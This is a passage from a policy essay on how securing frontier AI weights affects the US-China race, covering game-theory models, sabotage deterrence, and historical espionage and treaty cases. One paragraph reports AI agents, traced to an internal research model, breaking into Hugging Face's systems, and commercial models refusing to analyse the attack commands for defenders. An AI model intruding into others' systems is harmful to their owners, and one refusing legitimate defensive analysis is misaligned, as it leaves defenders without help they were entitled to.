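On the other side of the dilemma, Katzke and Futerman describe three conditions under which a country could race without a serious risk of war. They find problems with all three:

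- Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. But rivals could watch its data centres, energy use, suppliers and researchers.
- Rivals might believe they could win. But the race would then be so close that nobody had time for safety.

The third condition suggests how some theft could reduce the risk of war, because a rival that expects to copy the winning system has less reason to attack it. Good security removes that expectation, so the long lead that would give the United States time to be careful could also frighten its rivals most. This problem is smaller if AI brings only gradual military advantages, because losing the race would then be less dangerous.

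### Would the leader use the time for safety?

In Armstrong's model, the leader uses any extra lead to add precautions until it has taken them all, because it gains nothing from winning by more. Real leaders can also use a lead to earn money or gain power. Fudenberg and Koh show that even a firm that is willing to pace may first race past the safety threshold, because more capable models earn higher profits. It then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up.

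In Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed and 75% if the leader races with no follower. Even security that stopped the follower completely would therefore remove only about five percentage points of risk unless the leader also slowed down.

The way a leader slows down also matters. A 12-month pause reduces the risk to 29% if the leader moves computing power from capability research to safety research, but only to 71% if it uses all its computing power to serve customers. A limit on monthly risk raises the total risk to 97%. The limit slows the leader mainly near the end, when its AI is most dangerous and the follower has time to catch up.

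Some evidence suggests that companies will give up part of a lead for safety. Anthropic has postponed its next model and has also paused new frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Zvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic makes such sacrifices only sometimes, and that in some cases it may have had little choice.

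The US government seems less willing to slow down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed doing so and said that "whoever wins AI wins". A government with that view would probably use better security to stay further ahead. Security would then make winning more valuable without adding much safety.

Even a cautious company may be unable to use a longer lead over China, because its closest rivals are American. In Armstrong's model, safety depends on the gap between the top two teams. If the second team is another US company one month behind, stopping Chinese theft does not widen that gap. The leader could slow down by several months without falling behind China, but it would lose first place to its American rival. US companies would have to slow down together to use the extra time.

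The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?* identifies a tension in Amodei's proposal, which asks the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China. The aims are compatible if security and chip limits give the United States spare time and it uses that time to slow down. But the column draws on Roussel and colleagues' model to argue that a follower stops racing when it takes the danger more seriously, and that cutting its chip supply won't persuade it. Security can also increase the follower's fear of losing, which would work against the restraint Amodei wants from China.

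Better security does make it less risky for US companies to slow down by delaying the release of new models. ChinaTalk considers a scenario in which they keep new models in-house for an extra six months. If following US companies closely is worth about six months of progress to China, the delay would set China back roughly as much as it set back US releases, and the balance between the two countries might hardly change. But this works only if nobody steals the models before release, so companies that plan longer safety tests have a good reason to improve their security first.

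### What if both sides become secure?

The example with theft after the race assumed that whichever side lost could steal from the winner. The table shows what happens if one or both sides can protect their AI. The lead is still 0.2, and an attempted theft still succeeds half the time.

| Who can steal the AI if it loses | Leader's safety level |
|---|---|
| Either side | 0.30 |
| Only the follower | 0.27 |
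| Only the leader | 0.20 |
| Neither side | 0.20 |

The leader's security has the larger effect because it removes what the follower could gain through theft if it lost. Once the leader's AI is secure, securing the follower's AI has no further effect in this example. If the leader's AI is still vulnerable, better security for the follower reduces safety slightly, because the follower would keep more of the prize if it won.

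China's leading AI companies publish the weights of most of their models, so American companies have little need to steal them. That could change if the Chinese companies took the lead, because a government that saw AI as decisive might not let them publish a winning model. Both countries would then have models to protect, and each would have more to fear if the other won.

If both sides improve their security, they could also hide their progress from each other, which makes restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. *Information in risky technology races* also concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial, at least in the early, uncertain stages of development.

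A company can protect its weights without hiding its capabilities if it keeps the weights in a restricted data centre but lets outside evaluators test its models and publish the results. Being this open is harder when a company also wants to protect its algorithmic insights, because tests of unfinished models and visits to research teams may reveal its methods as well as its progress. Rivals that want to be secure without alarming each other could therefore share what their models can do while keeping secret how they built them.

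## What will a rival do once it cannot steal?

A rival that can no longer steal from the leader can do more of its own research, hire people who know the leader's methods, build on models that other developers release, or keep distilling the leader's models. If none of this keeps it competitive, it can try to stop the leader through sabotage or a military strike, which could be far more dangerous than theft.

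### Research and hiring

In Gan's model, halving diffusion gives the leader almost three more months before the follower catches up. But this assumes the follower's own research stays the same. Gan also compares followers that start at the same speed but rely on diffusion to different degrees.

| Follower, six months behind | Initial speed | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 81% of its progress from diffusion | Full | 12.0 months |
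| Diffusion halved, own research unchanged | About 41% slower | 14.9 months |
| Diffusion halved, own research raised to make up for it (diffusion share 41%) | Full | 7.6 months |

The last two followers learn from the leader at the same rate, but one catches up in about half the time. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, but a follower's own research doesn't, and it speeds up as the follower adds computing power. Security therefore gives the leader more time only if the follower can't replace what it used to steal.

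Replacing it would be hard. The follower in the last row does its own research about 3.2 times as fast as the one in the first row. Research speed in Gan's model grows with the square root of computing power, so that speedup would require about ten times as much computing power.

A smaller response would cancel only part of security's benefit. In the simple version of Gan's formula, a follower that is six months behind and gets 80% of its progress from diffusion catches up in 12.1 months. Halving diffusion raises this to 16.5 months. If the follower then doubled the computing power it used for research, it would catch up in 13.2 months. It would need about 2.6 times its original computing power to get back to 12.1 months.

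A follower that already used half its chips for research could double that share only by serving no customers. Anything more would take new chips, so limits on chips make security more effective. The follower's response could also grow over time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that China already promotes domestic chips and other inputs to reduce its reliance on foreign suppliers. Some evidence also suggests that espionage displaces a thief's own research, so preventing theft could bring some of that research back.

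When a follower hires a researcher from another employer, it gains know-how from the old job and the new research that person does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that talent still moved between leading companies and between countries.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that trying to make AI projects secure against a superpower could drive researchers abroad. If a US company barred its foreign staff from sensitive work, for example, some of them might take what they already knew to a Chinese competitor.

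### Why followers give their models away

A follower can also release its weights and let others improve them. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models when this makes sense, defining each developer's payoff as its position in the race minus that of its best competitor. A developer that releases its weights gains from outside improvements and from a better reputation, which helps it recruit, but its competitors also learn from the release.

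For example, suppose the leader is at 10 and the follower is at 7. Either would gain 1 by opening its model. The leader would gain only 0.3 by learning from the follower's model, while the follower would gain 3 from the leader's.

| | Both stay closed | Only the follower opens | Only the leader opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's position | 10 | 10.3 | 11 |
| Follower's position | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Leader's advantage | 3 | 2.3 | 1 |

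Opening a model helps the follower and hurts the leader. In general, a developer should open its model if it gains more from doing so than its best competitor does. Weaker competitors may gain even more, but that matters to the developer only if one of them becomes its best competitor.

According to the model, better security in the United States could encourage Chinese companies to publish, because if they fell further behind, American companies would have less to learn from their models. Chinese companies would have a reason to stop publishing if they took the lead.

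This fits what happened in 2026, when most leading Chinese companies published their weights and the top US companies kept their best models closed. But Mladenovic and colleagues don't test their model on data, and companies have other reasons to publish. Commey points out that China's government promotes open-source AI abroad, and that Meta opened its Llama models partly because business customers wanted to run and adapt them on their own computers.

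### What is the value of locking up one country's models?

Commey's model treats theft as one of several routes to a comparable AI model. Each route has a yearly rate of success, and the rates add up. If a rival could succeed through theft at a rate of 0.4 a year and through all other routes at 0.8, its total rate would be 1.2, and it would wait ten months on average. Stopping theft would lengthen the wait to 15 months. If the other routes had a combined rate of 2, stopping theft would lengthen the wait only from five months to six.

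Open-weight models are an increasingly fast way for a rival to get close to the capabilities it cannot steal. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the best ones performed about as well in its cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In internal tests between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model.

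Even a perfectly protected US model might therefore have a freely available equivalent within about half a year. Protection would still help in a race, because a published model that is months behind won't put a rival in first place. But securing one country's models protects that country's lead better than it keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American work, though, protecting that work would slow them down and so also delay the models they publish.

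Withholding a model can also hurt the people who would use it for defence. Commey compares sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, with a large group of defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software. In the main example, attackers obtain a comparable model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. After a year, 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have one. Releasing the model would therefore raise access by 39 percentage points among attackers and 50 among defenders.

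Security can reverse this. If it cut the attackers' rate to 0.5, only 39% of them would have a comparable model after a year, and withholding the model would delay attackers more than defenders. A developer that wants to keep a dangerous model from capable attackers should therefore make sure they can't steal it.

This comparison leaves out attackers with few skills or resources, who have almost no other way to get such a model. Their misuse is one of the main arguments against publishing. The harm could also be permanent, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions that included both factors. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44%, giving selected defenders early access before publishing in 31%, keeping the model closed in 18%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages aren't probabilities, and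 they depend heavily on the assumptions. Keeping the model closed was best in 8% of combinations when the range of assumptions was narrower, and in 32% when it was wider.

If a rival state already has an equivalent model, withholding another one doesn't reduce what that state can do. Withholding then makes sense only if the misuse and permanent harm it prevents outweigh what defenders lose.

Defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, discovered that AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later traced the break-in mainly to one of its internal research models. When Hugging Face investigated, commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' commands, apparently because their safeguards treated the material as an attack. The company finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model.

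### Can the threat of sabotage prevent a race?

A follower can try to slow the leader down instead of catching up. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of this could prevent a race to superintelligence.

A state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it controls the system or loses control of it, so they have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. If every state expects this, none gains by bidding for dominance, and all hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both would be destroyed.

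A rival that cannot steal model weights could still attempt covert sabotage, or escalate to open cyberattacks and physical attacks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, lists data centres and their power supplies among the possible targets.

Deterrence needs a clear line that a state must not cross, and critics doubt that AI has one. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is an obvious event to respond to. AI capabilities develop more gradually, and a rival may not know when a project has become dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that training a model with a certain level of hacking ability could be the line. But a rival would need to learn the results of the leader's internal tests.

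The threat must also be credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that it isn't, because neither the United States nor China could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that even states at war have rarely carried out cyberattacks with a large effect. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage. The saboteur might have to succeed repeatedly, though, because the leader could restart its training.

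MIRI's *Refining MAIM* tests the proposal against established conditions for deterrence, including clear lines and credible threats, and concludes that it falls short.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers the critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival gained a permanent advantage. States would probably threaten sabotage anyway, it argues, so it is better to make those threats stabilising. This is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it doesn't show that deterrence would work. A frightened state might attack even if it couldn't stop the project, and the leading state might not believe the threat until the attack came.

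Even successful deterrence might not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better chips and training spread across many sites to make large data centres less necessary, which would leave fewer obvious targets. A state could also attack because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system. But an unrestrained race could lead to war too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might give safety researchers more time. They prefer cooperation but don't reject deterrence.

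### Root's sequence of games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is less optimistic about sabotage. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but both choose sabotage. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the game.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| US cooperates | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
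| US sabotages | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

Each country does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so in this game both countries attack. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, hope that the threat of sabotage will make attacks unnecessary.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", powerful new weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. These make it more valuable to get ahead and more dangerous to fall behind. If the payoff for sabotaging alone rose from 7 to 9, and the payoff for being the only victim fell from 1 to −5, both countries would have an even stronger reason to sabotage.

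Repetition often makes cooperation easier, as it does for the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose each country in the table above cooperates until the other sabotages it, and then sabotages in every later round. Cooperation is sustainable if the chance of another round is at least 25%. But Root finds that repetition intensifies the competition.

A lasting advantage could explain this result. Suppose one successful act of sabotage leaves the victim unable to retaliate, so the attacker gets 7 in every later round. The attacker then gains an extra 1 in each round instead of only once, for a total gain of 10 over ten rounds.

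The possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation even less stable. If an attack can destroy a rival's ability to respond, each country has to worry that the other will strike first, and even a country that would prefer peace may attack out of fear.

Root's last change adds shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to other groups. These could make cooperation possible. Suppose they lower each country's payoff in the first table by 2 if one country sabotages and by 3 if both do. The payoff for sabotaging alone then falls from 7 to 5, below the 6 from mutual cooperation. The payoff for mutual sabotage falls to 0, and the payoff for a country that cooperates while the other sabotages falls to −1.

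The game is now a trust dilemma, in which each country should cooperate if it is more than 50% sure the other will. But this holds only if a country can reduce the danger by holding back. In Tan's model, the danger is the same whichever country deploys first, so it doesn't affect either country's choice. Root expects cooperation to focus on nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI away from others. Two rivals could agree on that even if neither trusted the other to slow down.

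### Does protection against theft also block sabotage?

Many defences against theft, such as vetting employees, checking suppliers and isolating networks, also protect against sabotage because they make it harder for an enemy to reach a model. That protection could weaken deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues compare protecting AI projects from sabotage to missile defence, which can make nuclear deterrence less stable because a protected country has less to fear from retaliation. They also consider security against a superpower implausible and likely to escalate tensions.

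According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, deterrence by sabotage needs security strong enough to stop non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. That roughly corresponds to SL3 or SL4 on RAND's scale for securing model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic are at about SL3 or slightly below, and reaching SL5 could take them past that range.

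A government that can no longer sabotage its rivals covertly might turn to something worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that deterrence would then depend on threatening missile attacks, which could lead to nuclear war.

An original example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a follower thinks there is an 80% chance that the leader will get far ahead and dominate it, which would be a loss of 100. If the follower would then have a 50% chance of escaping domination by stealing the leader's AI, the risk falls to 40%. The follower loses 10 if it tries covert sabotage, which works half the time. It loses 60, including the expected retaliation, if it launches a missile strike, which works 90% of the time. Strong protection cuts the success rate of covert sabotage to 10%.

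An attack is worth the risk of domination × the chance that the attack works × 100, minus its cost.

| The follower's options | Value of covert sabotage | Value of a missile strike | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and sabotage both possible | 10 | −24 | Sabotage |
| Only theft blocked | 30 | 12 | Sabotage |
| Only sabotage blocked | −6 | −24 | No attack |
| Theft and sabotage both blocked | −2 | 12 | Missile strike |

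Blocking sabotage alone prevents an attack, because the trailing rival still hopes to steal the AI later. Blocking theft as well removes that hope and leaves a missile strike as the only attack worth making. Security against both could therefore increase the risk of war, even though it makes every covert operation less likely to succeed.

The result depends on the cost of a strike. If that cost were above 72, as it might well be against a nuclear power, the follower wouldn't attack, and the leader would have little to fear from racing ahead. The example also leaves out the possibility that the leader holds back because it expects an attack, which is the aim of deterrence.

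Some defences, such as limits on outgoing traffic, do much more against theft than against sabotage, because a thief has to get a very large file out of a data centre while a saboteur only has to damage something inside it. A leader could use such defences to protect its lead while leaving a rival some means of stopping it. But few governments would knowingly leave that opening, especially since criminals or dishonest employees might use it too.

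Secrecy about progress creates a separate problem, because a rival needs to know how far a project has advanced to decide whether to attack it. If the leader hides its progress to protect its algorithmic insights, a frightened rival may attack a project that is not close to superintelligence.

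## What have past thefts and past agreements shown?

Game theory can show how theft might change a race, but not how much time it saves a follower or how much research it causes a leader to lose. Past cases give some evidence on both, and on whether rival governments keep their promises about security.

### Stolen atomic bomb designs

Soviet spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The most valuable information they supplied was the design of the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The scientists in charge of the Soviet project had reason to fear execution if their first test failed, and getting the design from two sources reassured them that American intelligence hadn't planted a false one. The spies also supplied methods for enriching uranium, plans of the plant at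 Oak Ridge and a tiny sample of uranium-235.

The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway estimated that spying had saved it two to three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, is less sure, and points out in *Red Cloud at Dawn* that Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that they may have saved no time. But the stolen design did spare them uncertainty, because they knew it would work.

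Soviet spies had described the design by 1945, so for most of those four years the Soviet Union still needed uranium ore, reactors, plants to extract plutonium, and thousands of engineers and workers. The Western Allies had tried to corner the world's best uranium ore, and collecting enough uranium-235 for a simpler bomb from the poor ore that remained would have been slow and expensive. The poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, however, so the stolen plutonium design helped the Soviet Union get around the Allies' control of the ore.

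Chips now play much the same role as uranium did. A follower that stole algorithmic insights would still need chips to test and use them. But an insight that gets more out of scarce chips could weaken export limits, as the plutonium design weakened control of the ore. Theft of model weights is more worrying, because weights are closer to a finished bomb than to a design. A state that could run a stolen model would soon see how good it was.

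The few spies who did this damage made up less than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's staff, though several held senior positions. The FBI and army intelligence shared responsibility for catching them but didn't get along. The project's director, General Leslie Groves, worried more about Congress discovering the cost than about spies.

Even a gain of a year or two can matter. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would keep the United States out. The theft may also have made an agreement less likely. The discovery of one of the spies, Alan Nunn May, added to the distrust between governments that were discussing international control of nuclear weapons in 1946.

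### What theft costs the victim

In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) used court filings, government announcements, news reports and other researchers' lists to collect 164 publicly known attempts to steal trade secrets and other confidential business information from US firms. Of these attempts, 126 succeeded. China was the suspected beneficiary in 79% of the 164 attempts.

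They then compared each victim with other firms in its industry, before and after the spying began. The two groups had followed similar paths beforehand. Within five years, the victims' revenue and research spending had fallen by about 40% relative to the other firms, and the losses lasted for up to a decade.

Firms targeted in the 38 failed attempts showed no decline, which suggests that the successful thefts did the harm, rather than that spies chose firms that were about to decline. In one failed attempt, a technical director at the paint company Valspar copied trade secrets to take to a new job with a competitor in Shanghai, but investigators arrested him before he could deliver them. The evidence of harm is stronger for revenue than for research spending, where the difference between successful and failed thefts isn't statistically clear.

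Whole industries seem to have suffered too. US exports in the targeted sectors fell by 60% over ten years, while Chinese exports fell at first and then recovered, with no net gain. Kao and Tadepalli call these effects surprisingly large. They suggest that the victims were often among the biggest firms in their fields and that spies returned to the same industries. The result for China is less certain, because Chinese exports also rose in sectors where the spying failed. The sample also includes only publicly known thefts, which may not be typical.

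If AI companies responded in the same way, preventing theft would protect both the leader's lead and its research budget. In Armstrong's model, a lead can give the leader time for precautions. But with its budget intact, the leader would also reach dangerous capabilities sooner unless it chose to slow down. Under the square-root rule in Gan's model, a company that cut its research computing by 40% after a theft would slow down by about 23%, and better security would prevent that slowdown.

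The effect on a leading AI company would probably be smaller. Kao and Tadepalli found the heaviest revenue losses in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology stays valuable for longer. A frontier AI model is overtaken within months even without theft. Victims cut their research only in less concentrated industries, perhaps because dominant firms still earned enough to pay for it. Frontier AI is concentrated, with a handful of companies dominating the industry.

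A theft could speed up the victim's competitors. Other firms in a targeted industry hired 5% to 10% more scientists afterwards and were slightly more likely to file a patent. They may have wanted to get ahead of the stolen technology, or to take the victim's place.

Kao and Tadepalli also expected victims to become more secretive, but found no sign of it:

- They filed at least as many patents per dollar of research as before.
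- They were no less likely to patent with inventors in China or elsewhere abroad.
- Other firms cited their patents as often as before.

The number of Asian scientists at these firms fell by 50%, compared with 30% for other scientists, a difference that is only marginally significant. Employees' reviews gave no sign that the firms had become less inclusive, so Kao and Tadepalli think many Asian scientists left because they had better options elsewhere, though the evidence for this is indirect.

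Patents are public, so they reveal little about how firms handle their secrets. A victim could have restricted access to its files or spent more on cybersecurity without changing any of these measures. Still, the firms apparently thought working with foreign scientists was worth the risk. An AI company that makes the same judgement may leave its insights exposed even after a rival steals some of them.

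### What theft gains the thief

The records of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, make it possible to measure how much a country gains from stealing industrial secrets. The Stasi kept a database of everything its informants in the West sent back between 1970 and 1989, almost 190,000 items, with keywords describing each one. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the keywords to match items to industries. They then tested whether industries that received more stolen information caught up faster with West Germany in productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital.

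East Germany's spying narrowed its productivity gap with West Germany, though the overall effect was modest. Without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. East Germany remained far behind despite one of the most successful spying programmes on record.

A small share of the information produced most of the benefit. In an earlier version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) report that the Stasi gave its "very valuable" rating to only 2.8% of the items it assessed. Stolen information also helped more in industries where East Germany was already close to the West, presumably because its engineers could use it. Chinese AI companies have excellent engineers and are only months behind, so they should be able to use a good insight quickly.

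East Germany fell further behind West Germany in computers and electronics, even though its spying targeted that industry most. The 2017 version puts West Germany's productivity advantage in the industry at 376% in 1972 and 416% in 1989, and estimates that it would have reached 562% without the spying. According to OODA Loop, Meyersson said spying is "a way to keep up" but not a way to become a world leader.

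Stealing also replaced some of East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information went on to file fewer patents. The 2017 estimates imply that without the spying, extra domestic research would have made up for about a quarter of the lost productivity. This supports the worry that a follower will do more research once it can no longer steal, but suggests the follower would recover only part of its loss. China might recover more, because Chinese companies have several other sources of technology, including distillation, while Western trade embargoes left East Germany with few.

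Theft was also very cheap. The 2017 version puts the benefit to the East German economy in 1988 at about 7.3 billion Deutsche Mark. The last head of the foreign intelligence service testified that its operations cost 13.5 million Deutsche Mark and 17.5 million East German Mark a year. Those cost figures may leave out a lot, but the benefit would have exceeded the cost even if the spying had cost a hundred times as much. A security measure that only makes theft several times more expensive may therefore not deter a state.

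East German spying had almost no measurable effect on West German productivity, but Kao and Tadepalli found heavy losses among American victims. Competition probably explains much of the difference. East and West German firms sold mostly in separate markets, so an East German firm that improved its products took few customers from West German firms. American and Chinese AI companies often compete for the same customers, so a theft could both help the follower and hurt the leader.

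### A promise not to steal

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an understanding on hacking for commercial gain. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage, according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015). They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline. The published terms include no inspections or penalties.

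The promise required little of the United States, which already treated commercial hacking by states as unacceptable. China was under pressure to accept. In May 2014, the US Justice Department had charged five Chinese military officers with economic espionage, and in April 2015 Obama had given himself the power to impose sanctions over stolen trade secrets. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rollins, Lawrence et al., 2015) notes that Obama warned of "countervailing actions" nine days before the announcement. The threat of sanctions changed China's incentives, which a promise alone would not have done. The US Treasury's threat in 2026 to sanction Chinese companies over distillation relies on the same kind of pressure.

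The US security firm FireEye tracked 72 hacker groups that it believed were based in China or working in China's interests. The table combines FireEye figures reported by The Cipher Brief and the Council on Foreign Relations.

| Date | Active intrusions by the groups |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | About 60 |
| Early 2015 | Just over 30 |
| Around the time of the understanding | About two dozen |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 10 |

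By these figures, roughly two-thirds of the fall in Chinese economic cyber-espionage came before the two presidents promised anything, though many people at the time credited their understanding. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90% fall in two years and said China appeared to be keeping its word.

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014 and offers several explanations. Xi was bringing the military's hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Security firms had publicly exposed some of the groups, and the US government had begun to press charges. The timing fits the May 2014 charges better than the understanding, but Xi's reforms were under way in the same months, so the figures can't separate the effects of the charges from those of the reforms.

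The number of intrusions is also a poor measure of the damage. FireEye could see only part of what the hackers did, and intrusions by more careful hackers are harder to count. If a few valuable items account for most of the benefit, as they did in East Germany, a government could cut its intrusions by 90% and lose much less than 90% of the benefit. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into company networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the understanding, and their targets included semiconductor firms.

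Any restraint by China didn't last. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that Chinese hackers had returned to commercial theft in 2017, according to SC World. Segal, in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, reports that the institute concluded China was clearly or probably breaking its understanding with the United States and similar ones with Australia and Germany. Much of the hacking had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers made fewer but better-aimed attacks. US intelligence agencies reported in 2018 that theft continued "at lower volumes" than before the understanding, according to *Chinese theft continues in cyberspace as new threats emerge* (2018). That November, the US government publicly accused China of violating the understanding.

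Not everyone agreed that China had broken its word. The Washington think tank CNAS (2018) saw fairly limited evidence of intrusions that blatantly violated the exact terms. That finding reflects the terms as much as China's conduct, because a government that hires contractors can deny that it "knowingly" supported a theft, and an outsider would have to prove both who ordered the theft and why.

In *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm*, Burke (2021) suggests several reasons for the breakdown. China may never have meant to keep the promise for long, or Xi may have seen it as a personal commitment that ended when Obama left office. The two presidents also never defined the line between commercial hacking and hacking for national security, and both sides tacitly accepted the latter. Many new technologies have civilian and military uses, so a government can steal them in the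 name of security. In Kao and Tadepalli's data, 88% of the industries that spies targeted made such dual-use products, compared with 47% of industries in general.

This gap would matter even more for AI. A frontier model can both write advertising copy and find flaws in military software, so almost any theft of its weights could count as national security spying. The 2015 wording also covers only theft by computer, so it would not prohibit a government from recruiting an employee to steal the weights.

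The understanding did have one lasting effect outside the two countries. Two months later, the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies, adopted almost the same wording. Burke argues that this probably couldn't have happened without the earlier deal, because a global promise that left out China would have missed the country accused of most of the theft. An AI agreement between the two leading states may likewise be the quickest way to a wider one, though any loopholes in the first will carry over.

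### A promise to guard

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material obliges governments to protect their nuclear material from thieves, rather than asking them not to steal. Negotiators adopted it in 1979, and both the United States and the Soviet Union ratified it in the early 1980s, when relations between them were very poor. It came into force in 1987, and China joined two years later.

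The convention sorts nuclear material into three categories by type and quantity, and sets minimum protections for each during international transport. Two kilograms of plutonium are enough for the highest category. Protections for that category include escorts who watch the material constantly and, when it is stored along the way, guards and trustworthiness checks on anyone with access. Members may not export nuclear material without assurances that the shipment will be protected to these standards, so the convention also affects countries that haven't joined.

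Members must also make the theft of nuclear material a crime, prosecute or extradite suspects, and help one another recover stolen material. At first the protection rules covered only civilian material in international transport. A 2005 amendment extended them to civilian material and facilities inside each country and added protection against sabotage. The amendment took almost 11 years to come into force because two-thirds of the members had to ratify it.

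Nobody inspects members of the amended convention to see whether they comply, and the convention sets no penalty for a country that guards its nuclear material badly. Each member tells the International Atomic Energy Agency which laws it has passed, and the agency shares this information with the other members. The agency also sends teams of experts to review a country's protection, but only if the country asks. Members met in 2022 to discuss whether the amended convention was still adequate.

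The amendment also lets each government make its own assessment of the threat and requires it to apply the main principles only as far as is "reasonable and practicable", so two countries could both comply and still have very different security. Without inspections or public test results, it is hard to know how much the convention has improved protection. Its largest gap is that it excludes military material, even though most of the world's weapons-usable material is in military hands.

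These limits help explain why rivals could accept the convention. It protects mainly against terrorists and criminals, whom the American and Soviet governments both feared. Each government gained if the other kept its uranium secure, and neither had to reveal its weapons or stop spying. States that compete over AI similarly share an interest in keeping powerful models away from criminals, and could agree to guard them without trusting each other much.

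The comparison does not hold when the likely thief is another member. Neither superpower needed to steal the other's plutonium, because each could make its own, but a follower in an AI race has a strong reason to take the leader's weights. A careful inventory can also reveal that plutonium is missing, but not that a file has been copied, because the original stays in place. If an AI agreement exempted military systems, governments could use the exemption for their most capable models, the ones a rival would most want to steal.

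## What would a shared security standard change?

A shared security standard would set minimum protections for model weights and insights, as the nuclear convention does for uranium and plutonium. Any company can already protect its models as well as it likes, so a standard would matter only if companies invest too little in security when each decides alone.

AI companies probably invest too little in security when each decides alone. A company that improves its security bears the whole cost and delay, but a theft from it would also harm its competitors and the public. Its security is also worth less if a competitor leaves a comparable model poorly guarded, because a thief can take that one instead.

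### How one company's neglect affects another

The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied this problem among airlines. In 1988 a bomb in a checked bag destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. Heal and Kunreuther (2004) recount in *Interdependent Security* that terrorists had checked the bag in Malta with an airline that had minimal security. It changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it. Pan Am's own checks did not protect the flight from a bag that another airline had let through.

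An airline can avoid this problem by checking transferred bags itself, as El Al did, but an AI company can't inspect a competitor's servers.

In an earlier paper of the same title, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) found that identical firms often have two equilibria, one in which all of them invest in protection and one in which none does.

The table applies their game to two AI companies with comparable models, using invented numbers. An unprotected company has a 30% chance of losing its weights to a foreign rival. Full protection costs 25 and prevents this. A theft from either company costs both of them 100, because the rival gets much the same model either way. A second theft does no further harm. Each cell gives the expected costs, with company A's first.

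| | B protects its weights | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A protects its weights | 25, 25 | 55, 30 |
| A doesn't | 30, 55 | 51, 51 |

If B protects its weights, A does better by protecting its own, because protection costs 25 and the expected loss from theft without it is 30. If B doesn't, protection only lowers A's chance of a theft from 51% to 30%. That reduces A's expected loss by 21, less than the cost of 25, so A also leaves its weights unprotected. The game is therefore a trust dilemma, and A should invest if it thinks B is more than 44% likely to do so.

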